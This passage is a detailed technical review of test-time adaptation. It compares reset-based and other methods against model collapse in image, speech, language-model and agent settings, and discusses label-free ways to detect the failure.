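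The reset interval and the base method can therefore explain RDumb's low score, but not why PeTTA's accuracy ranged from 13% to 36%. Hoang and colleagues report a single run, but a lucky run is an unlikely explanation, because the nine runs that Lim and colleagues averaged had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. A better source model is also an unlikely explanation. Hoang and colleagues list a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, but their source model's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 18.0%, the same as in the other papers. The version of PeTTA that Sójka and colleagues ran worked well on other streams, reaching 83.7% on repeated CIFAR-10-C, compared with 81.1% for RDumb. The cause of the disagreement on CCC remains unknown.

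It makes little difference to the comparison with RDumb, because even PeTTA's best result, 36%, is slightly below what the other three groups measured for RDumb.

### Longer intervals on correlated streams

Hoang and colleagues also tried longer reset intervals on their recurring, correlated streams. One version reset RoTTA after each full visit, or about every 1,140 to 2,340 steps, which is much closer to the original RDumb's interval. The table gives average error in percent.

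| Stream | Reset every 1,000 images | Reset after each visit | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 31.9 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 36.6 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| DomainNet-126 | 44.3 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 72.8 | 67.6 | 60.5 |

The longer reset interval removed most of PeTTA's lead on the two CIFAR streams but left it seven points ahead on ImageNet-C. Hoang and colleagues conclude that PeTTA is better than resetting at every interval, and that nobody could know the right interval in advance.

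However, resetting after one visit is too early for RoTTA on ImageNet-C, where its error kept falling until the third visit (68.3%, 62.1% and 61.8%). Resetting it after every third visit would give an average error of about 64.1%. EATA improves faster, with errors of 60.4% and 59.3% on its first two visits. Resetting it after each visit would give about 60.4%, almost the same as PeTTA's 60.5%, and resetting it after every second visit would give about 59.9%. These estimates assume that a model repeats its earlier results after a reset. That was roughly true of RoTTA, whose error stayed between 67.0% and 68.1% when it was reset after each visit.

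Resetting can't fix EATA's high error on CIFAR-10-C, which was already 81.6% on the first visit because EATA handles correlated batches badly. Resetting only removes errors that build up over time, so a base method like RoTTA, with its balanced memory, was a sensible choice for that stream.

### EATA on CCC-Hard

The results for EATA on CCC-Hard also conflict. Its accuracy was 8.7% in the 2023 tests but 0.8% in the replication by Lim and colleagues. Both groups averaged nine runs with a ResNet-50, and the standard deviations were under one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The later version may have had a weaker penalty, but neither group isolated the cause.

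In the 2023 results, EATA was within a point of RDumb on CCC-Hard. In the replication, RDumb was nine points ahead, although its results changed by at most about half a point at any difficulty level. On CCC-Medium, the results for ETA, which is RDumb without the resets, differed by almost 18 points between the two studies.

Resetting probably makes results easier to reproduce. Two code bases may differ slightly in how they process images or round numbers. When a model learns from its own predictions, a small difference can grow over the 117,000 steps of a CCC run and may determine whether the model collapses early, late or not at all. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps, so the difference can grow only until the next reset.

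### Tent on CIFAR-10-C

Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse over 100 million images of CIFAR-10-C. In the main results table of Sójka and colleagues, however, Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy over 20 repetitions, which contain only 3 million images, while the source model scored 56.5%. Tent scored 77.8% on a single pass, so the decline came from the longer stream.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may explain the difference. Sójka and colleagues used Adam on CIFAR-10-C, with a learning rate of 0.001. Press and colleagues list plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for Tent, with a rate of 0.00025. Tent's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With SGD, the updates shrink too, so adaptation slows. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which keeps the updates large even when the gradient is small. If Press and colleagues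 also used SGD on CIFAR-10-C, their model may have almost stopped changing long before the end of the stream.

A comparison in the later paper also suggests that step size matters. When Sójka and colleagues reduced the batch size to 10, they lowered the learning rate in proportion. Tent still collapsed, but it averaged 39.0% instead of 20.1%, despite making 6.4 times as many updates with noisier batch statistics.

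These results show that "Tent is stable on CIFAR-10-C" is too broad a claim. It needs to specify at least the optimiser, learning rate and stream length.

### Choosing settings without labels

Engineers normally choose a learning rate by trying several and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires labels. The adaptation loss is not a safe substitute for accuracy, because a collapsed model can have lower entropy than one that works well.

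Sójka and colleagues call this an open problem, citing *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) among other work. They also cite that paper for the finding that results depend strongly on the quality of the source model. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2026) is about choosing models without labels.

The papers that compare methods with RDumb dealt with the problem in different ways:

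- Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval on four held-out corruptions and otherwise followed the methods' original implementations.
- Hoang and colleagues stayed close to the original settings for competing methods. For PeTTA, they used one penalty strength and loss on the corrupted images and another on DomainNet-126.
- Lim and colleagues tuned ASR, their adaptive reset method, on a small part of one CCC-Hard run.
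- Sójka and colleagues took settings published for short streams and used them on long ones. They made an exception for PETAL, whose learning rate they cut to a tenth because it often performed poorly.

The choice of tuning stream can determine whether a method works at all. Lim and colleagues compared several formulas for how slowly ASR's reset threshold should change. Tuning on CCC-Easy would have selected a formula that gave 51.5% accuracy there and 42.4% on CCC-Medium, but only 0.3% on CCC-Hard. The formula they chose gave 51.2%, 42.4% and 21.4% on the same three streams.

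Sójka and colleagues measured how much the learning rate affects the ranking. They used four long streams (CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, each repeated 20 times) and chose the rate in three ways. The table gives average accuracy in percent. They used true labels to choose the rate for the last two columns, but used labels from every stream only for the last.

| Method | Published rate | Tuned on ImageNet-C only | Tuned on each stream |
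|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 47.2 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| CoTTA | 51.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 50.1 | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| RoTTA | 47.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

With its published settings, RDumb averages 57.3% on these four streams, slightly more than any method in the first column. CoTTA beats it by about two points if tuned separately on every stream, but falls 17 points behind if tuned only on ImageNet-C. Most of that loss comes from CIFAR-10-C, where the reused rate gives 11.2%, close to random guessing among ten classes. The comparison in the last column is slightly unfair to RDumb, which might have improved with the same tuning.

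CoTTA's random restoration has the same weakness. Restoring 10% of the weights at each step gave CoTTA its best result on CIFAR-10-C (73.1%), but on ImageNet-C the same setting cut accuracy from 52.8% to 29.0%.

### How batch size changes the ranking

Over five long streams (the four above and CCC), RDumb had the highest average accuracy with batches of 64, at 53.3%. EATA followed with 50.5%, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had 50.4%. With batches of 10, RDumb dropped to fifth place with 46.2%, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher led with 48.8%.

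Part of the drop has little to do with resetting, because RDumb measures its normalisation statistics on each batch and ten images give a poor estimate. On DomainNet-126, batch statistics alone scored 49.6% and RDumb 51.5%, both below the source model's 54.7%. AdaContrast, RoTTA and PeTTA average their statistics over many batches, and PeTTA's overall accuracy hardly changed (46.6% with batches of 64 and 46.3% with batches of 10). RDumb's reset interval may also have been too short for the reduced learning rate.

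With batches of 64, RDumb's three-point lead in average accuracy depends on CIFAR-10-C, where it beat EATA by 19.5 points. EATA beat RDumb by 1.6 to 2.9 points on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, and would lead by 1.4 points on average without CIFAR-10-C. RDumb was the most accurate method only on CCC, but came first on average because it had no very bad result.

### Methods that beat RDumb

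The next table shows how many percentage points methods without scheduled resets were ahead of or behind RDumb on CCC in tests by Lim and colleagues. C-MAE is a 2024 method based on masked autoencoders, networks that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
| ROID | +0.4 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | +1.4 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
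| EATA with ReservoirTTA | +2.0 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| CMF | −0.2 | +1.2 | −8.9 |
| PeTTA | −12.6 | −16.8 | −3.8 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| REM | +6.2 | +7.5 | −12.3 |
| ROID | +0.9 | +1.7 | −9.0 |
| C-MAE | −8.8 | −7.0 | +3.7 |

With a ResNet-50, ROID beat RDumb at every level without resets, and ReservoirTTA, which keeps separate models for different conditions, increased ROID's lead. With the vision transformer, no method in the table won at all three levels. REM had the largest gains on the easier levels, but to choose it for those gains, an engineer would have to know that conditions will never become as bad as CCC-Hard.

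Methods can beat a reset by more when conditions repeat, because a reset erases what the model learned and could reuse. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, Sójka and colleagues found CoTTA 11.1 points ahead of RDumb with batches of 64. CoTTA was 3.0 points ahead on ImageNet-R but collapsed on the other three streams. AdaContrast with a frozen teacher beat RDumb by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.4 on DomainNet-126, but lost by 13.4 on CCC.

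RDumb depends on ETA's loss as well as on resets, so a method can beat RDumb without beating resets in general. Adding fixed resets to ROID slightly raised its average on CCC, so part of ROID's advantage over RDumb comes from its better adaptation method. ReservoirTTA did no better overall than fixed resets with the same base method, averaging 30.7% against 32.9% with ETA, 33.7% for both with EATA, and 35.2% against 35.1% with ROID. On CCC, ASR and ABR showed the clearest improvements over a fixed schedule. Both still reset the model, but they adapt the timing and extent of each reset.

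## Can failure be noticed without labels?

Everything known about which methods fail comes from streams with true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Its operator sees only images, predictions and confidence. Confidence is a poor sign of failure, because entropy minimisation raises it whether or not the predictions are right. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) shows that as Tent's accuracy fell on a changing CIFAR-100-C stream, the model became more confident and its predictions narrowed to a few classes.

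A narrowing range of predicted classes is a better sign of failure than the model's confidence, but it may only reflect a real skew in the incoming data. The concentration signals that trigger some resets have the same limitation.

### Counting changed predictions

Press and colleagues use entropy minimisation itself to estimate accuracy in *The Entropy Enigma*. If the source model already separates the classes well, adaptation has little to rearrange, so few predictions change. If the source model does badly, many change. Their method, Weighted Flips, works as follows:

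1. Classify 1,000 test images with the source model.
2. Adapt the model to the stream for 1,000 steps with RDumb.
3. Classify the same images again and find those whose predicted class has changed.
4. Add up the changes, counting each by the confidence percentile of the original prediction, so that reversing a confident answer counts most.
5. Convert the total x into an accuracy, in percent, with the curve 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

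If 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.5, x is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. On 23 ImageNet-scale data sets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next best method. The largest error was 21.6 points, on a collection of unusually difficult photographs. The method uses no labels from the test stream, but Press and colleagues fitted the curve to labelled clean and corrupted images.

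The estimate is for the source model before adaptation, and RDumb's resets keep the model from collapsing during the measurement. Press and colleagues therefore didn't test the method on a collapsed model, and it would probably fail on one. For a model that labels every image "car", x would be zero and the curve would give an accuracy of 76%. Small numbers of changed predictions are already a problem on CIFAR-10, where zero to five changed per data set and the estimates were off by 16.6 points.

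An operator could still use Weighted Flips to estimate how well the unadapted model would do on the current images, which is the threshold for collapse, but would also need an estimate for the adapted model.

### AETTA: disagreement under dropout

AETTA estimates the adapted model's accuracy without labels or source data. For each batch, it runs the model ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measures how often these predictions differ from the normal ones. Lee and colleagues prove that this disagreement equals the expected error if the dropout versions behave like independently trained models and the share of them predicting each class matches the true class frequencies.

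A collapsed model breaks the second condition, because its versions agree on the same wrong answer. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when predictions are skewed:

estimated error = disagreement × (E_max / E_avg)³

E_avg is the entropy of the batch's average prediction, and E_max is its highest possible value. Suppose the road camera's dropout predictions disagree with its normal ones on 20% of images, and the batch's average prediction is 0.66 car, 0.24 bus and 0.10 truck. E_avg is then 0.85 and E_max is 1.10, so the estimated error rises to about 44%.

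Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on failing models. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy on the changing CIFAR-100-C stream. Tent and EATA deteriorated on this stream, while the other three methods improved.

| Basis of the estimate | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 58.3 | 76.6 | 24.1 | 36.3 | 27.2 |
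| Accuracy on 1,000 labelled source images | 11.0 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 19.4 |
| AETTA | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

The second row suggests a simple check. A model that has failed completely also fails on clean images, so testing it on a small store of labelled source images can reveal the failure. A working model is much more accurate on these images than on corrupted ones, so the test gives little information about how well it handles corruption.

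AETTA's correction assumes that each batch contains many classes in similar numbers. If a batch contains only buses, a model that labels them all correctly looks collapsed. The correction can also be wrong on a balanced stream when there are more classes than images in a batch. With 1,000 classes and 64 images, a model that is certain and correct about 64 different classes has an E_avg of 4.16 out of a possible 6.91, so AETTA multiplies its disagreement by 4.6. This may be one reason for AETTA's larger errors on ImageNet-C, which reached 28.3 points for RoTTA with a ResNet-50.

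Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger resets, either when the last five were lower than the five before or when estimated accuracy fell below a limit such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six methods, compared with 8.7 for resetting at every change of corruption. The gain came from Tent (36.8 points) and EATA (48.6). SAR, RoTTA and a third method each lost 5 to 6 points because false alarms triggered resets they didn't need. The comparison didn't include resets at a fixed interval, as in RDumb.

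### POEM: betting against the source entropies

AETTA's estimate comes with no limit on how often an alarm based on it will be false. Sequential tests can provide such a limit, even if someone checks them after every image. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) tests whether prediction entropies on the test stream follow the same distribution as the source model's entropies on source images. Its method, POEM, needs some held-out source images to measure the distribution of source entropies, but no labels.

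For each test image, POEM finds u, the share of source images with a lower entropy. If the hypothesis is true, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. POEM starts with one unit of imaginary money, S₀ = 1, and bets on whether u will be above or below 0.5:

S_j = S_{j−1} × (1 + ε_j (u_j − 0.5))

The stake ε_j lies between −2 and 2, and POEM sets it using earlier images only. A positive stake is a bet on high entropy. Suppose the stake is 1 and four foggy images arrive:

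| Image | u | Factor | Money after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.11 |

If the hypothesis is true, the factor averages 1 and no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is then at most one in 20, so reaching 20 is strong evidence against the hypothesis. If u stayed at 0.9, nine images would be enough to reach 20.

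POEM can also bet on low entropy, so it should detect the excessive confidence of a collapsed model. But entropy can change without a loss of accuracy, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a new mix of classes could also trigger needless adaptation.

The same bets control how POEM adapts the model. It replaces u with

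Q(u) = ½ ε u² + (1 − ε/2) u

and updates the weights to move the image's entropy towards the source entropy at that rank. With a stake of 1, a u of 0.9 becomes 0.855, so the update lowers the entropy slightly. With a stake of zero, Q(u) equals u and nothing changes. On clean ImageNet images, the stake stayed near zero and the weights hardly moved.

Unlike Tent's loss, this target doesn't reward complete certainty about every image, but a model could match the source entropies and still predict the wrong classes. With a vision transformer adapting to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, POEM averaged 67.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for EATA. The longest stream that Bar and colleagues describe has 112,500 images, or 1.5% of a CCC run, so their results provide little evidence about slow collapse.

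### Monitoring the error rate

Schirmer and colleagues test for harm more directly. Their monitor raises an alarm when the adapted model's average error since deployment exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a set tolerance. Without test labels, it has to infer the error from uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest class probability. It calls a prediction uncertain if this value is above a threshold. The true error is then

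share uncertain − share uncertain but correct + share confident but wrong

The monitor can measure only the first term. It replaces the second with the corresponding share on labelled source images and omits the third. If 45% of test predictions are uncertain, and 8% of source predictions were uncertain but correct, its estimate of the error is at least 37%. With a source error of 20% and a tolerance of 5 points, that would trigger an alarm after allowing for sampling error.

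The conclusion holds as long as the share of uncertain but correct predictions hasn't grown by more than the share of confident but wrong ones. Schirmer and colleagues found that this condition usually held for adapted models, but only test labels can confirm it. If the condition holds and the images are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20% with their settings.

One test of the monitor made a model collapse by running Tent on images with mild Gaussian noise at a learning rate of 0.1, 400 times Tent's usual rate for ImageNet. Within a few steps, the model gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. The monitor probably worked because it re-tunes its uncertainty threshold at every step by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images. When a collapsed model gets nearly all of these wrong, the best threshold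 marks almost every prediction as uncertain. In other tests, using 100 source images instead of 1,000 delayed the alarm little or not at all.

This was a sudden collapse near the start of a stream. A later collapse would take longer to detect, because the monitor averages over the whole deployment. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate for 10,000 batches and then gets everything wrong. Its average error passes 25% only after another 667 batches, or about 43,000 images, even if the monitor has every label.

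An alarm also doesn't show that adaptation caused the error. On severe Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method, because it compares the error with the source model's error on clean images rather than on the same noisy images. An operator could also monitor an unadapted copy for comparison, but severe Gaussian noise was the one case in which the monitor's assumption failed throughout the stream.

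### Observations that are not exchangeable

The limits on false alarms also depend on how the observations relate to each other. A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but hourly temperatures aren't, because a warm hour usually follows another warm hour.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in forecasting. The study used three frozen forecasting models and five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. An adapter corrected each 96-step forecast using past errors. A monitor ranked each new error among recent ones and triggered a protective response once it had accumulated enough evidence that errors were unusually large. Both the adapter and the monitor used the true values as they became known, so this monitor was not label-free.

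The deployed monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs without artificially damaged data. It used shortcuts that weaken its formal guarantee, so Han and colleagues also applied the standard version of the test to saved errors. That version raised an alarm in all 180 runs, whereas exchangeable errors would have triggered alarms in at most nine on average. Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in weather or traffic.

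A simulation without any change gives clearer evidence. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of the 96 true values used to score them, so one surprising value affects many scores in a row. The standard test raised false alarms in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh values, and in 58 or 59 when forecasts shared values. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation. The frozen models' errors on the real streams also set off the test, so the problem can appear without adaptation.

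Responding to the alarms also caused harm. When the true values arrived immediately, forecasts diverged in 60 of 450 runs with the full protective response, but in only one without its reset. That reset changed the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty and didn't restore source weights, so the result isn't evidence against RDumb.

The image monitors have a similar weakness. If a bus stands in front of the road camera for nine frames and each has a u of 0.9, POEM's money in the example above passes 20 units, though the camera has effectively supplied only one observation. Taking frames further apart would help but would slow detection.

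### Would a few labels do better?

In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, their monitor detected rising error only slightly sooner when it saw every test label than when it saw none. The larger benefit of labels is that they remove the need for assumptions about uncertainty. None of these studies tests how few labels would be enough for an adapting image classifier.

A rough calculation suggests that a large failure can be detected with few labels. Suppose someone labels 100 randomly chosen images, and the source model gets 60 right while the adapted model gets 30. The 30-point gap is more than four times its standard error of about 7 points. Detecting a 5-point gap with similar reliability would take several thousand labeled images if each model were tested on a separate sample.

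If both models run on the same images, only the images on which they disagree need labels, because an image that both put in the same class can't affect the gap in accuracy. This is the comparison that the definition of collapse requires, and a real run of buses doesn't distort it. The operator has to keep a copy of the source model, but methods that reset or anchor the weights already store one. Repeated checks would still need a sequential test to limit false alarms.

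## Does the same failure occur outside image classification?

Models that label pixels, transcribe speech or write text can also get worse the longer they learn from their own outputs. In segmentation and language modelling, researchers greatly reduced the decline by freezing the model that supplies the training targets. Resets have worked less consistently, and on some speech streams resetting on a fixed schedule did worse than never resetting.

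*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* distinguishes learning, which changes a system's weights or other stored state, from extra computation, which usually leaves no lasting change. Errors can build up from one input to the next only if the system stores something. To count as the same failure, the errors must also come from the system's own outputs. This excludes the forecasting adapters in the previous section, which learned from true values.

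### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation model classifies every pixel, so wrong pseudo-labels can multiply in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested CoTTA on real images of fog, rain, snow and darkness, with each condition lasting a random length of time. CoTTA's score fell each round and ended just below the source model's in the third.

Sójka and colleagues also varied the learning rate in their longer test on simulated scenes that change from day to night, using one image per batch. The table gives CoTTA's average overlap score over the 20 repetitions. The source model scored 58.4.

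| Learning rate | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the usual rate | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 10 times | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| Usual rate | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| One tenth | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| One hundredth | 61.5 | 61.7 |

With an averaged teacher, the score fell over the repetitions at every rate except the lowest. Freezing the teacher helped most at high rates, but the best results came from the smallest updates, where the choice of teacher hardly mattered. Much of the three-point gain over the source model may therefore come from recomputing the normalisation statistics, which CoTTA does for every batch.

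### Transcribing speech

Speech recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 predict a character for each short slice of audio, so entropy minimisation works much as it does for images. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

SUTA, a 2022 method, minimises entropy on each utterance and then restores the source weights. *Dynamic Model-bank Test-time Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a version that keeps the adapted weights for the next utterance. The tests used recordings with added background noise, arranged in an easy stream and a hard stream of 2,500 utterances each and a long stream of 10,000. The table gives word error rates in percent.

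| Method | Easy | Hard | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 32.7 | 74.6 | 61.0 |
| SUTA, restored after every utterance | 24.0 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| SUTA, weights carried over | 37.3 | 83.6 | 100.3 |
| AWMC (averaged teacher) | 25.8 | 66.1 | 60.6 |
| DSUTA, no resets | 24.0 | 45.6 | 43.2 |
| DSUTA, fixed resets | 22.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DSUTA, dynamic resets | 22.7 | 39.8 | 35.8 |
| Model bank, no replacement | 22.3 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
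| Model bank | 22.0 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

When SUTA carried its weights over, its error was 12% to 14% higher than the source model's on the short streams and 64% higher on the long one. The long stream also switches between noises at random, so length may not be the only reason.

On recordings of children's speech, carrying the weights over raised the word error rate to 197.5%, compared with 60.1% for the source model. Wrong and missing words can account for at most 100 points of that, so the system must have added almost as many words as the children spoke.

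DSUTA, a method from 2024, keeps two copies of the model. The slow copy learns at intervals from stored utterances. The fast copy starts from the slow copy's weights, adapts to the current utterance and transcribes it. Resetting the model after each apparent shift in the data lowered the error on all three streams, whereas resetting it at a fixed interval raised the error on the hard and long ones. This is the opposite of what RDumb would suggest, although another interval might have worked better.

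Wang and colleagues propose a model bank that stores several adapted copies of the model. For each utterance, it averages the predictions that are confident and stay stable when the audio is slightly altered, then updates the copies that made them. Removing the stability test raised the error on the long stream from 35.0% to 40.5%, while removing the confidence test raised it only to 36.0%.

A copy returns to the source weights after a set number of updates or a long period without use. The update limit resembles RDumb's schedule, but the copies can reset at different times, so the system doesn't have to relearn everything at once. Without these resets, the error was 0.3 points higher on the easy stream and 9.5 points higher on the long one. The full method beats DSUTA with dynamic resets by less than a point on every stream.

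### A language model that learns from its own text

The most detailed evidence about the cause comes from Luo and colleagues, who studied language models that change some of their weights during use. After each chunk of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the model takes one gradient step towards predicting that chunk better. This lets it retain information from text it can no longer access.

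Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a book, and then the model wrote 105 chunks itself. The researchers regularly measured how well it predicted later passages of the same book, then restored its state so that the test couldn't affect the run. They reported this as a loss in nats, where an increase of one nat means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability.

In the main comparison, two versions of each model generated text and took it back as input, but only one kept the updates from that text. Keeping the updates raised the loss by 3.01 nats per token for a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. An increase of 3.01 nats makes the correct token about 20 times less likely. The models had different training histories, so these figures don't show how the damage depends on size.

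The two versions stayed close for roughly the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a short test would have missed the decline. The updates improved predictions when the model learned from real text, so they weren't harmful in themselves. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model without a special update mechanism, behaved similarly. At one learning rate, its predictions worsened by 1.23 nats when it learned from its own text and improved by 0.17 nats when it learned from real text. At a tenth of that rate, learning from its own text did no clear harm.

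Luo and colleagues then separated several possible causes:

- **Generated text might be poor training material.** They let a frozen copy write the text while another copy learned from it. The extra loss was only 0.05 nats for the smallest model and 0.07 for the middle one, so generated text did little harm unless the learning model also wrote it.
- **The weights might simply have moved too far.** In a matched test, the model that learned from the frozen copy moved about 60% further from its starting weights than the model that learned from its own text, but suffered far less damage.
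- **The model might predict badly because it has just read bad text.** They gave saved, degraded text to a fresh model. Reading it added 1.61 nats, and also learning from it brought the total to 3.87. The weights therefore stored 2.27 nats of the damage, and the rest came from having the text in view.

The frozen copy plays the same role as a frozen teacher. The distance result also supports Hoang and colleagues' view that the distance between weights is a poor indicator of harm.

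By the end, the text was almost entirely repetitive, scoring 99% on a measure of repeated four-token sequences, compared with 2% for the version that discarded its updates. This resembles class collapse, but repetition is only part of the problem, since penalising it still left 0.88 of the 3.01 nats.

The damage was also uneven. Late in the stream, learning from a saved passage did 0.75 nats of damage on average, but the median was below 0.01. Every case of damage above half a nat came from four of the 24 generated texts. An average over many runs can therefore look like a moderate decline when most runs are fine and a few have failed.

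### Resets and real text

Resetting the smallest language model's adapted weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. Resetting every 32 chunks left 64% of the damage. The trade-off is better for RDumb, because ETA adapts quickly and then declines slowly. A reset also leaves the recent text in the language model's context, so after a long interval between resets, the model may continue from its own degraded text.

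Mixing in real text prevented most of the harm if it came often enough. When real text replaced 21 of the 105 generated chunks at even intervals, about 7% of the harm remained. With 33 real chunks grouped into bursts, 60% remained. An image classifier's mistakes corrupt only the labels, whereas a language model that takes its own output as input can corrupt both the inputs and the targets.

Luo and colleagues also propose Settlement, which keeps an update only if it doesn't worsen predictions on a separate passage of real text. The method prevents damage mainly by rejecting updates from the model's own generated text. For the smallest model, it accepted just 22 of 936 such updates and ended within 0.07 nats of the version that kept no updates. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113.

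### Agents that learn from their own actions

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter language model attempted 274 tasks in sequence. Without learning, it completed 78% of the first 140 and 87% of the last 134. When it learned from its own actions after each task, with the smaller of two update sizes, the figures were 60% and 28%. Two of the three runs completed none of the last 134 tasks, while the third completed about 83%. With Settlement, which here used success on other tasks as its check, the agent completed 91% of the last 134, but the advantage over no learning across all 274 tasks was too small to be reliable.

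When an agent in a simulated online shop learned from its own actions, the share of tasks it completed exactly fell from 16.0% to 10.5%, but its average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.33 to 0.44. When a frozen copy of the agent chose the actions to learn from, the share completed exactly was 18.0%.

### Majority votes as pseudo-labels

Test-time reinforcement learning is closer to image classification, because it chooses the pseudo-label from competing answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the attempts that gave it. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but only three of ten attempts give it, while four give 15 and the other three each give a different answer. Training then rewards 15, which makes it more common in the next round.

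*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this loop can make a wrong answer dominate and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Once the correct answer stops appearing among the attempts, training can no longer reward it, just as it can no longer reinforce a class that a classifier has stopped predicting.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often each problem's pseudo-label changes. Pseudo-labels tend to change less often before the model locks onto one answer. But they also stop changing when the model settles on the correct answer, so the method needs other signals to tell the two cases apart.

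*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tests a broader group of methods that take their rewards from the model's own outputs. All of them eventually collapsed, whatever their settings. The paper attributes this to a shared mechanism that strengthens the answers the model already prefers, which helps only as long as the model's confidence matches correctness and otherwise does harm. According to the paper, such rewards are still useful for test-time training, and rewards based on outside checks may avoid the limit.

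These methods usually train repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so their decline reflects more training rather than a longer stream.

### Outputs without a fixed set of classes

The comparison with classifiers is weakest for free text. A classifier can compute its entropy by summing over all its classes, but a language model has far too many possible texts to do the same. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* that an exact update based on token entropies has two parts. The first makes the model more certain of each token in the text it has produced, and the second makes texts with low total entropy more likely. Methods that copy the classifier's loss include only the first part.

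The total entropy is a sum over tokens, so a model could lower it by producing fewer tokens. A model that always returned an empty transcript with complete certainty would have zero entropy, like a classifier that labels every image a car with complete certainty. Endless repetition can also have low entropy, because each token is easy to predict from the last. Huang and colleagues reset their speech recogniser after every utterance, so their experiments don't show whether it would drift towards such outputs over a long stream. In one example, adaptation stopped the source model from repeating itself.

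The warning signs used for classifiers are also harder to apply. The effective number of classes and the count of changed labels both require outputs that fall into fixed categories. Votes on a final answer provide such categories for mathematics problems, but not for essays or conversations.

Language models do have one advantage over image classifiers, because ordinary text contains its own labels. Someone has to label each image to check an image classifier, but the next word in a passage written by a person is already known. Settlement relies on this, and it works only if the system can tell which text a person wrote.
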